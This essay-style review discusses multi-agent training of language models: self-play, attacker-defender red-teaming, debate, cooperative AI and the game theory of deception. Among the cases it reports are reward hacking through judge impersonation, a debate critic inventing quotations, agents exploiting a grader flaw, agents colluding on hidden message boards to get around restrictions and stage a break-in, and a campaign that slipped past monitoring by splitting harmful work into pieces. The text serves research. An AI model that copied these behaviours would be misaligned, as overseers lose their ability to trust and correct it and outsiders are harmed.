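Tasks that change during training therefore seem to help, even without an adversary. *SPADE* uses one model to both design tasks and solve them. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it beat the strongest method that used a fixed set of tasks by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests. The designer gets no reward for making a task impossible. Such a system can supply problems suited to the solver's ability without rewarding one player for another's failure.

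The problems don't have to be games either. Li and colleagues had the same teacher model solve ordinary puzzles and mathematics problems, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an equal amount of the resulting text. The trained model reached 60.8 per cent, compared with 62.5 for their generated games and 60.6 for SPIRAL's three games. For one of the four models they tested, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, the ordinary problems were better by 5.8 points. Games still have the advantage that nobody needs to supply the answers, but most of the benefit at this stage comes from training on a stronger model's reasoning.

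None of the main comparisons in these three papers tests self-play against the same amount of RL on problems the model solves alone. Without that comparison, they can't show that competition teaches reasoning better than solitary practice does. The results support a weaker claim, that competitive games are a usable source of practice that is easy to generate.

### Attackers that train defenders

The safety argument depends more directly on an adversary. A model trained against a fixed list of attacks may learn to resist only those, whereas an attacker that is also learning can look for attacks that still work. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker-defender method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, each round starts with a request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites it to disguise which it is, and the defender replies. A separate classifier decides whether the request and the reply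 were harmful and whether the defender refused. Both players reason privately before they write. The attacker earns a bonus for keeping the original intent, which stops it from turning every request into a harmful one.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this game to produce a safe defender. Suppose the defender tries to maximize its score, the attacker tries to minimize it, and a plain refusal always scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender must average at least zero, because it could always refuse. No request can then produce a score below zero, because the attacker would switch to that request. The result holds only to the extent that the scorer judges safety correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

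In practice, the defenders became safer but still often gave harmful replies. On one test of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct originally gave harmful replies 74.2 per cent of the time. Training against fixed attacks lowered this to 50.5 per cent, and self-play lowered it to 37.2. An automated attacker that could keep trying over several turns still succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts, down from 76. The gains also appeared when the researchers used scoring models not used in training, so they were not specific to one classifier.

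Training against an adapting defender also kept the attacker's tactics varied. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used one tactic for 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30 per cent.

Self-play made some models less useful. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 93.6 per cent of disguised but harmless requests, down from 98.4, and it did worse on a test of general helpfulness. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became much worse at conversation until the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into its training. Another drawback, which these tests would not detect, is that the network that learned to refuse manipulation also practised it. OpenAI avoids this by using a separate model as the attacker.

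### Why a contest before a judge might favour truth

Debate applies the same idea to answers that a judge cannot easily check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge may be unable to solve a problem but still able to check any single line of a solution. A wrong solution contains a bad line somewhere, and a critic who wins by defeating the solver has an incentive to point to it. If the solution is right, the critic has to invent a fault, which the judge can also check. The solver's best strategy is therefore to give a correct solution, as long as the judge finds real faults more convincing than invented ones. Both sides must also be trying to win, since two models that colluded could easily fool the judge.

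Prover-verifier training also trains the judge. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 version, a small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. A stronger prover learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in one role and incorrect ones in the other. The verifier then trains on the new incorrect solutions, and the cycle repeats. The method aims to produce solutions that a weaker checker can follow, and Liu and colleagues cite the work for improving legibility.

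Early evidence on trained debaters was modest but favourable. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a grader's mistakes, and RLAIF is RL in which an AI model does the grading.

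Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the model writes a solution, then plays a critic who argues that the solution is wrong. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

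When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. It had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90 per cent of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. A solver trained with a critic did not learn to do this, and its accuracy held steady. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent for the solver trained alone, 74.7 per cent for the solver trained by debate, and 77.3 per cent for a solver rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training alone and rewarding correct answers directly. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no improvement, which is better evidence for the value of a learning opponent than any of the game studies provide.

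The critic behaved much worse. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Without a word limit it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think a debater will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied the same weakness in AI judges that have no reference answer, and showed that fooling the judge can raise a model's score by at most 1 minus its accuracy. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 points, but one that is right 30 per cent of the time can gain up to 70. The danger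 is therefore greatest on hard problems, where debate is meant to be useful.

### Which judges does debate help?

People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed participants debates about unfamiliar science and technology, having arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though a fall that size could be chance. The debaters had no training in debate, so the experiment does not show how people would fare against the kind of critic that Kenton and colleagues produced.

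*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that untrained debaters helped an AI judge in three of five pairings on programming and puzzle tasks. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The judges that Kenton and colleagues weakened failed to check the critic's claims, but letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy.

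### Narrow skills and unmeasured honesty

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is sceptical of self-play in its older form. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that contests between agents develop only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought the idea had found a better use in debate and prover-verifier training. The gains in mathematics from game training count against a strict version of his claim about narrow skills. But the game-trained models in SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith have about 12 billion parameters or fewer, far below the leading systems of 2026, and models that already reasoned well gained the least.

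A larger gap in the optimistic case is that these studies measure almost only ability. SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith report test scores and win rates. In SPIRAL, training raised the model's win rate from 49.6 to 84.0 per cent on Truth and Deception, a game held back for testing. Liu and colleagues count this as strategic skill, and it may be no more than that, since an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 75.5 per cent. Nobody checked whether the trained model had become less truthful elsewhere. Self-RedTeam's evaluation includes TruthfulQA, but that test measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, not whether it would mislead someone to get its way.

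The omission is hardest to ignore in debate training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a commentary on the DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a determined defence lawyer. Because developers would keep only the solver's first answer, they accept that the critic may lie. They expect debate to help with alignment by catching cheating that training would otherwise reward and that could grow into a general willingness to cheat. But the critic and the solver are the same network, which was rewarded for honest solutions in one role and for bluffing in the other. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect on deception to future work.

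## The case for training agents to cooperate

In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, one network played both solver and critic, and it behaved differently under each role's reward. That fits a third view of multi-agent training, that the danger comes from what developers reward, not from the presence of other agents. People who hold this view also argue that models will increasingly work among other models whose users want different things, and that a model trained only alone has had no practice at this.

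### The cooperative AI programme

Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, set out a research programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They define a cooperation problem as one where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Much AI research had tried to make single agents more intelligent, and work on groups often assumed that every agent wanted the same outcome. Agents trained only on a shared reward never meet a partner with a reason to lie, so Dafoe and colleagues wanted more work on mixed-motive games, where trust, deception and commitment become problems.

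They divide the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate each with self-driving cars. A car needs to understand what others on the road want and believe. A pedestrian looking at a phone, for example, may not have seen it. The car also needs to communicate, to follow a police officer's wave and to tell other drivers why it has stopped in a narrow car park.

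Commitment means binding oneself to a later action. Suppose a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking a driver behind. Blocking is worth 4 to the waiting driver and 0 to the other. If the waiting driver makes room and the other drives on, the waiting driver gets 5 and the other gets 3. But the other driver could take the space instead, getting 5 and leaving the waiting driver with 0. A waiting driver who foresees this keeps blocking. If the other driver could commit to driving on, both would gain.

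Institutions are the rules and organisations that make cooperation worthwhile, from informal norms to courts. For example, changing an auction's payment rule can make honest bidding the best strategy, even though the bidders remain as selfish and opposed as before. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, someone who values a painting at 10 has a reason to bid less. If the highest bidder instead pays the second-highest bid, bidding 10 is best. Bidding 8 saves nothing, because a rival's bid sets the price, and it loses the painting if the rival bids 9. Bidding 12 changes the result only if the rival bids between 10 and 12, and then the winner pays more than the painting is worth to them.

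This is a small example of the third view, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Economists have proved that for some kinds of collective choice, no rule can make honesty everyone's best strategy. Designers of training rewards may face similar cases.

### Models that pass alone and fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, gives the fullest version of the practical argument. It points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. It sorts the resulting failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, may collude. Making each agent faithful to its user does not prevent conflict, because users may want incompatible things.

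Small errors can also add up. If each of 50 agents in a chain makes a serious mistake 1 per cent of the time, and any one mistake spoils the result, the chain fails about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy checking the first may catch fewer of them than the error rate suggests.

Agents can sometimes cause harm together even when none of them makes a mistake that a test could find. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation) describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude for a spying campaign in 2025. One Claude agent split the work into harmless-looking pieces and others carried them out. Neither the agents' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the group, because the harm came from how the pieces fitted together.

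A Google DeepMind experiment, summarised in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), shows how agents' behaviour can change in a group. The researchers gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them that cheating would earn no credit. In the first hour, the group correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to "solve" the other 34.

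Only 9 per cent of the agents cheated without hesitation. Another 5 per cent held back at first and then joined in, while 24 per cent refused and protested, and the rest never noticed. The rules gave those who held back a reason to change their minds, because each solved problem left the pool and honest agents kept losing problems to cheats who had spent far less effort. Testing agents one at a time could not have measured how many would give in to that pressure.

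These cases strongly support testing models together, but they support training them together less strongly, because none compares a model trained with other agents to one trained without them.

### Cooperative abilities have two uses

Dafoe and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own programme, which is that the skills agents need to cooperate can also help them harm others. An agent that understands what others want and believe also knows their weaknesses. To cooperate with partners it cannot fully trust, it must learn to send messages they will believe and to recognise when they are lying, and a deceiver needs both skills. An agent that can make its promises credible can do the same for its threats. If a car in a car park could commit itself to blocking in a waiting driver until that driver gave up the space, it might never have to carry out the threat. People can also use what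 they learn about institutions to make others obey or to benefit a small group.

Even real cooperation can harm those outside it. Suppose two bidders in the second-price auction value the painting at 10 and 9. If both bid honestly, the seller receives 9. If the bidder with the lower value agrees to bid 1, the seller receives only 1, and the bidders can split the 8 they saved. A bidder acting alone gains nothing by lying in this auction, but bidders who trust each other can gain by lying together. For the same reason, developers who use one model to check another rely on the two models not colluding.

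Dafoe and colleagues reply that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability will probably do more good than harm. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. Dafoe and colleagues also point to history, where larger cooperative structures, from multicellular animals to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

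The chess comparison is the weak point when applied to AI, because it assumes that both sides train. A model's overseers, the people and systems that check its work, do not improve just because the model has practised on copies of itself. If the model gets better at seeming honest and its overseers get no better at detecting dishonesty, nothing offsets the model's gain.

Dafoe and colleagues also hoped to find abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. They suggest skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, because a listener can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. This gives little protection to an overseer who relies on the model's own reports. Their other suggestions, such as contracts that bind both sides and hardware that can verify what an agent observed, look more promising because they do not depend on the listener's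 judgement.

They also concede that competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within them, as it plausibly was in evolution, and that it may be hard to train either skill without the other. This makes their view less distinct from the others.

### The message boards of 2026

Agents may cooperate with one another against the people in charge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that in May 2026, during training, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared discoveries and ways around restrictions. In July, agents in a security test used a new board to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation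 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used this board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, though OpenAI also found agents that refused to take part. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts in which agents, probably a different group, shared answers on a German volunteer wiki.

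OpenAI sees a link to multi-agent training in the Hugging Face case. It trains models to divide work among several agents that communicate through an official tool. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that agents without the tool occasionally improvised their own channels during training, and that training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from training with the tool, where collaborating helps. In one training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

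This judgement is based on past records, and no experiment has tested it by removing the tool from training. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose. It is also not publicly known whether the agents on the wiki picked up the habit the same way.

If OpenAI is right, the training behind the message boards was cooperative. The incidents would then be poor evidence that competition makes models dangerous, and would give some reason to doubt that cooperation makes them safe. Incentives mattered too, because agents that could not pass honestly had the most to gain from one another's help in cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board.

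Anderson expects every kind of multi-agent training to bring its own hazards. Training a team on a shared result may teach agents to defer to the group and to write terse messages that people cannot follow. Rewarding each agent for its contribution may teach it to claim credit for others' work, and outright competition may teach exploitation. Fixing one problem can also cause another. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of a later model.

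OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to reward them for stopping safely when a task is impossible. This remedy gives models more practice with other agents under different rewards, in line with the third view. Anderson worries that a model trained to resist its peers may also become harder for people to correct.

### Where the three views part

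People on all sides accept that a model can learn to deceive and can learn useful skills from other agents. Their disagreement is about five questions that evidence could answer.

1. **Does winning reward deception?** People who fear competition expect lying to pay in most contests where one player can mislead another. If incentives decide, it should depend on the payoffs and on whether listeners can check claims or punish liars. Researchers can compare how honest and deceptive play score in the same game.

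2. **Do habits spread?** Reasoning skills learned in games improve scores in mathematics, but dispositions may not carry over in the same way. The case against competition needs deception learned against rivals to show up in ordinary work, and more often than after solitary training. If well-run comparisons keep finding no difference, most of that case falls.

3. **Does skill at reading opponents reach overseers?** A model that can infer what a rival believes might also infer what a grader will fail to notice. Or the skill might stay tied to the game, or mainly help the model understand what its users want. Tests would need to show whether training against opponents makes a model better at evading a monitor, and whether it then does so without being asked.

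4. **Do messages stay readable?** Agents that earn reward only for results may drift away from ordinary language, and their overseers could then miss both deception and collusion. Supporters of debate expect a judge who must follow the argument to prevent this. Cooperative training carries the risk as much as competition does, since teammates also gain from a private shorthand.

5. **Can developers repair the rewards?** If a change in the payoffs, or an algorithm such as Advantage Alignment that makes each agent take account of the other's gains, removes the harmful behaviour and keeps the skill, then competition as such is not the problem. If models merely learn to hide the behaviour, as Anderson expects when developers add a grader to catch it but leave it profitable, then keeping such training away from widely used models becomes the safer choice.

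## When a game rewards deception

Which kinds of deception help a player win depends on the game. A good opponent can make lying useless and still be unable to stop a bluff from working. For small games, theory can predict exactly which kinds of deception help and against which opponents, and experiments on language models can test these predictions.

### Lies, omissions, bluffs and broken promises

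Suppose someone is selling a car with a failing gearbox. The seller can lie and say the gearbox is sound. They can mention only that the tyres are new, which is true but leaves out what the buyer most needs to know. They can mislead without words by warming up the engine before the buyer arrives, so that the gears change smoothly. Or they can promise to pay for repairs and later refuse.

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel defines a lie as a statement with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false. A message or action is deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than something else the sender could have said or done. A lie need not deceive if, for example, everyone knows that letters of recommendation exaggerate and discounts them correctly. A true statement can deceive, as the remark about the tyres does. Sobel also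 distinguishes deception from damage, which occurs when a different message would have led the listener to a better decision. A bluff is a deceptive move that the player would not make if the other side already knew the facts.

Promises are harder to classify. Someone who promises to help after deciding not to is lying about their intention, but someone who means it and later changes their mind has not lied, although the listener may lose just as much. A game's record shows that a player broke a promise but seldom whether they meant it at the time.

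Intention is also hard to establish in a model. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions that refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. It intends an effect if it would be content to follow some other policy were that effect guaranteed anyway. It deceives another agent if it intentionally causes that agent's decision while that agent holds a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

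Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with 90% probability and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and then an onlooker, who wants to attack only a weak signaller, decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, so the onlooker attacks and the signaller gets 1. If it defends, it gets 2, because the onlooker knows that most defenders are strong and does not attack. If the onlooker were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, and this meets the definition of deception.

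The bluff works because few signallers are weak. If more than half were weak and all of them defended, the onlooker would do better to attack every defender.

### A bluff that the opponent expects

Kuhn poker, one of the games in SPIRAL's training, is small enough to solve completely. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (declines to bet). After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check, or can bet, and then the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

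At equilibrium, the first player bets a jack with some probability *a* between 0 and 1/3, bets a king with probability 3*a*, and never bets a queen. A bet with the jack is a bluff, since the jack cannot win a showdown. An opponent holding the queen knows that the bettor has a jack or a king, and that one bet in four comes from a jack, because *a*/(*a* + 3*a*) = 1/4. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding loses the 1 chip already in the pot:

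- calling: 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1
- folding: −1

An opponent holding the queen is therefore indifferent between calling and folding. If the first player bluffed more often, the opponent would always call, and if less often, the opponent would always fold.

The second player calls with the queen one time in three, which makes the bluffer also indifferent between checking and betting a jack. Checking loses 1 chip. Betting loses 2 chips to a king and breaks even on average against a queen (1/3 × −2 + 2/3 × 1 = 0), so it also loses 1 chip on average. The first player averages −1 with a jack, −1/3 with a queen and +7/6 with a king. The first player, who has to act with less information, therefore loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand ((−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18).

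The first player can give up bluffing without lowering their average winnings by setting *a* to zero, which means checking every card, even the king. The second player cannot. At equilibrium, the second player bets the jack one time in three after a check. If the second player stops doing this but otherwise plays as before, the first player can fold a queen to every bet, because a bet now means a king, and can bet every king. The first player then averages −1 with a jack, 0 with a queen and +7/6 with a king, which comes to +1/18 a hand. Refusing to bluff turns the second player's advantage into an equal disadvantage, so a reward for winning chips favours bluffing even when both players play perfectly.

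Whether an expected bluff deceives anyone depends on the definition of deception. A player holding the queen first thinks that a jack and a king are equally likely. After a bet, the probability of a jack falls to one quarter, while a check would have left it at one half or higher. If the bettor has the jack, the bet moved the opponent's belief further from the truth, so Sobel counts it as deceptive. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose work he discusses, reserve the term for beliefs that conflict with the facts of the game and how people actually play it. The queen's holder has no such belief, since one bet in four is a bluff. Under the behavioural definition, the queen's holder acts on a false belief when folding to a jack, but not when calling.

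The opponent understands the bettor's habits but is still wrong about this particular hand. Poker players accept this when they sit down to play. Someone who asks an assistant whether its code passed the tests has not agreed that a quarter of its reports may be bluffs, so bluffing would be a far more serious fault there.

### Talk in a two-player zero-sum game

Cheap talk, unlike a bet, puts no chips at risk, and that is enough to make it worthless between perfect opponents. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value *v*. The speaker has a strategy that averages at least *v* whatever the listener does, and the listener has a strategy that holds the speaker to *v*. Letting the speaker send a message before play begins doesn't change *v*, because the listener can ignore the message.

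1. The listener can ignore the message and play the strategy that holds the speaker to *v*, so at equilibrium the speaker cannot average more than *v*.
2. The speaker can send the same message every time and play the strategy that guarantees *v*, so at equilibrium the speaker cannot average less than *v*.

The speaker therefore averages exactly *v*, the same as if nobody had spoken. The proof still holds if the speaker has a hidden card, because a strategy is then a plan for every possible card. It also holds if both players talk.

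In the game where one player hides a coin and the other guesses which hand holds it, suppose the hider announces a hand before each guess. A guesser who ignores the announcements and guesses at random breaks even. A guesser who believes them 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per game (0.6 − 0.4) to a hider who always lies, and one who believes them 40 per cent of the time loses the same amount to a hider who always tells the truth. The hider gains by exploiting the guesser's predictability, and lying is only one way to do that.

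Truthful signals can also trap a suspicious enemy. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming waits in ambush on the worse of two roads and lights campfires there. The fleeing Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick and takes that road into the ambush.

Lying therefore helps in such a game only against imperfect opponents, which training always supplies. Early copies of a model play badly, a frozen opponent never corrects its mistakes, and a varied population contains some players that are easy to fool. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, analysed a mixed population in which some players follow simple rules, such as believing what they hear or assuming the opposite, and others reason correctly about everyone. If enough players on both sides reason correctly, the game has the same outcome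 as one without talk. If few do, a speaker who reasons correctly sends whichever message fools listeners who follow the most common rule.

The proof also gives no reason to expect honesty. When a listener ignores every message, lies and true statements earn the same reward, so RL has no signal to remove a habit of lying that it taught earlier. Learning can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because hiders learn to lie while guessers believe them and to tell the truth once guessers stop believing them.

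An opponent's mistakes can also lie in how it models other players. Sobel describes an example by Ettinger and Jehiel in which two players meet twice in a zero-sum game. These are the row player's winnings:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5 | 3 |
| **Down** | 0 | 7 |

Against a perfect opponent, the row player can expect 35/9 per round, or about 7.8 over two rounds. Suppose half of all row players are simple and always choose up, while the other half are clever and choose up in the first round and down in the second. The column player knows that clever players choose up half the time but doesn't distinguish between the rounds. After seeing up in the first round, the column player therefore puts the chance of a simple opponent at 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, although everyone chooses up in that round and the move gives no information about the opponent's type. Expecting up again,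 the column player chooses right. The clever player then switches to down and finishes with 5 + 7 = 12, having misled the column player without sending any messages. A player that models its opponents more accurately than they model it can gain a lot by encouraging their mistakes.

### When interests partly agree

Most advice comes from someone whose interests overlap with the listener's but don't fully match them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information can pass between them when the speaker can say anything without penalty. They found that the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

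Suppose an adviser knows the right budget for a project, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The client hears the adviser's message and chooses a budget *y*. The client's loss is (*y* − θ)². The adviser wants the client to spend *b* more than the right amount, so the adviser's loss is (*y* − θ − *b*)².

Exact reports cannot stay credible, because the adviser would add *b* if the client believed them. If the client expected this and subtracted *b*, the adviser would add 2*b*, and so on. Reports in coarse categories can stay credible, because moving up a category may push the budget much higher than the adviser wants.

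The condition for this follows from what happens at the boundaries. After hearing an interval, the client chooses its midpoint. Let the cuts between intervals be *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, with *t*₀ = 0 and *t*ₙ = 1 for *N* intervals. When the truth lies exactly on a cut *t*ᵢ, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the adviser's ideal budget lies halfway between the two midpoints:

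*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [ (*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranging gives

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the first has length *L*, the *N* intervals have a total length of *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

When *b* is 1/20, three intervals satisfy this (12/20 is below 1) and four do not (24/20 is above it). The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the others have lengths 5/15 and 8/15, so the cuts fall at 2/15 and 7/15. The adviser can say "small", "medium" or "large". These categories become less precise toward the top, where the adviser would otherwise be tempted to exaggerate. When *b* is 1/4 or more, even two intervals are impossible, and the client learns nothing.

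With three categories, the client's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 for a client who hears nothing. The messages are all true, but for a tenth of all possible budgets, a different message would have led the client closer to the right budget. For example, if the right budget is 0.48, the adviser says "large" and the client spends 0.73, when "medium" would have led to 0.30. The client listens anyway because the messages help on average.

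Both the client and the adviser would do better if the adviser had to tell the exact truth. The client's loss would fall to zero, and the adviser's would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025.

Someone who always believes the adviser may do better than a perfect player. The best lie to a fully trusting client adds *b* to the truth, so the client's loss is *b*², or 0.0025 when *b* is 1/20. That is less than a sixth of the loss at equilibrium. Trusting such an adviser is better than ignoring all advice until *b* reaches about 0.29, where both give a loss of 0.083. People therefore have good reason to trust someone who shares most of their interests, and a liar can exploit that trust. In a two-player zero-sum game, a listener has no reason to trust the speaker.

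In an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer that Crawford describes, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number, and a receiver then chose one. The receiver wanted to match the true number, while the sender wanted the choice to exceed it by 0, 1 or 2. When this gap was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When it was 2, the equilibrium was for receivers to ignore every report and choose 3. In practice, senders exaggerated, but their reports still rose with the true number, and receivers relied on the reports more than was good for them. A language model that has learned from human writing may start training with a similar mixture of honesty and gullibility, which would make early lies more rewarding than they would be in equilibrium.

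Whether claims can be checked affects which kinds of deception are possible. In the disclosure games that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts with cheap talk, a speaker can withhold evidence but not falsify it. Suppose buyers know that a seller has an inspection score from 1 to 5, but not what it is. A seller with a 5 shows it, so buyers infer that a silent seller has at most a 4. A seller with a 4 therefore shows the score too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. Sellers can benefit from staying silent only if buyers think there may be no score to show. Sobel notes that incomplete disclosure can be the only equilibrium under that kind of doubt. Checking statements against evidence should therefore reduce lies more than omissions, unless the checker also knows what evidence the speaker holds.

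### Hidden teams and third parties

Hidden-role games are zero-sum between teams, but the argument for ignoring all talk doesn't apply to them, because a villager who ignores everyone also ignores allies with useful information.

In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed the game of that name, also known as Werewolf. Each day all the players vote to eliminate one player, and each night the mafia, whose members know one another, eliminates a citizen. If no citizen has special information, discussion is useless because the mafia can copy whatever the citizens say or do. The citizens' best strategy is to choose a player at random. Everyone announces a number at the same moment, and the sum determines who is eliminated. The mafia's best reply is to take part as the citizens do. Every mafia member's claim to be innocent is then a lie, but it gives the others no reason to change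 their minds.

Under these conditions, the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia's size is on the order of the square root of the town's, so about a hundred mafia members are a serious danger to a town of 10,000. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) confirmed this square-root relationship with tighter bounds. If the town has one detective, who secretly learns one player's side each night, the mafia needs a fixed share of the population to have comparable chances, however large the town is.

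A detective also lets the mafia tell a more ambitious lie, that one of them is the detective. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the first provably optimal strategies for a game with a detective, in the case of one mafioso and one detective. Each player uses cryptography to publish a message anonymously. The detective's message contains a random order of elimination, encrypted so that the players can read it only by working together, one name at a time. The detective investigates players from the other end of the list and, on finding the mafioso, names them in a signed message that no one can forge.

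If two players claim to be the detective, everyone else is honest, so the others eliminate one claimant at random and, if the game continues, the other the next day. With five or more players, a false claim therefore always loses. With four, it wins half the time, while posing as an ordinary villager wins two times in three. The mafioso does best to imitate a villager all day and choose victims at random at night. Ordinary games of Werewolf have no such protocol, and their players are far from perfect, so a false claim may succeed there. That would show a weakness in the listeners or in how they check claims, and better checks should push a skilled deceiver towards quietly imitating a villager.

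Adding a third player can create trust even when all the scores add up to zero. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose left or right. If they match, Cass pays each of them 1 point, and if they don't, each of them pays Cass 1 point. Without talking, they match half the time and average zero. If Ann can announce her choice, they match every time and win 1 each. Now suppose Cass offers Ann 3 points to announce "left" and choose right. Ann ends up with 2 instead of 1, Cass loses 1 instead of 2, and Ben loses 1. Betraying Ben is valuable because he has good reason to trust Ann. A strategy game with several players, such as Diplomacy, offers many chances to profit from betraying someone's trust.

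The judge in a debate is another kind of third party. The proof that talk is worthless does not apply to debate, even if the two debaters have exactly opposed rewards, because a judge who ignored both would learn nothing.

### Reputation and repeated play

A player who will meet the same people again has more to lose by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a promise to deny the crime is worthless if the game happens once. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that both prisoners deny until one confesses, after which both always confess. Breaking the promise saves one year now and costs five extra years in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so keeping the promise is worthwhile if

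5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

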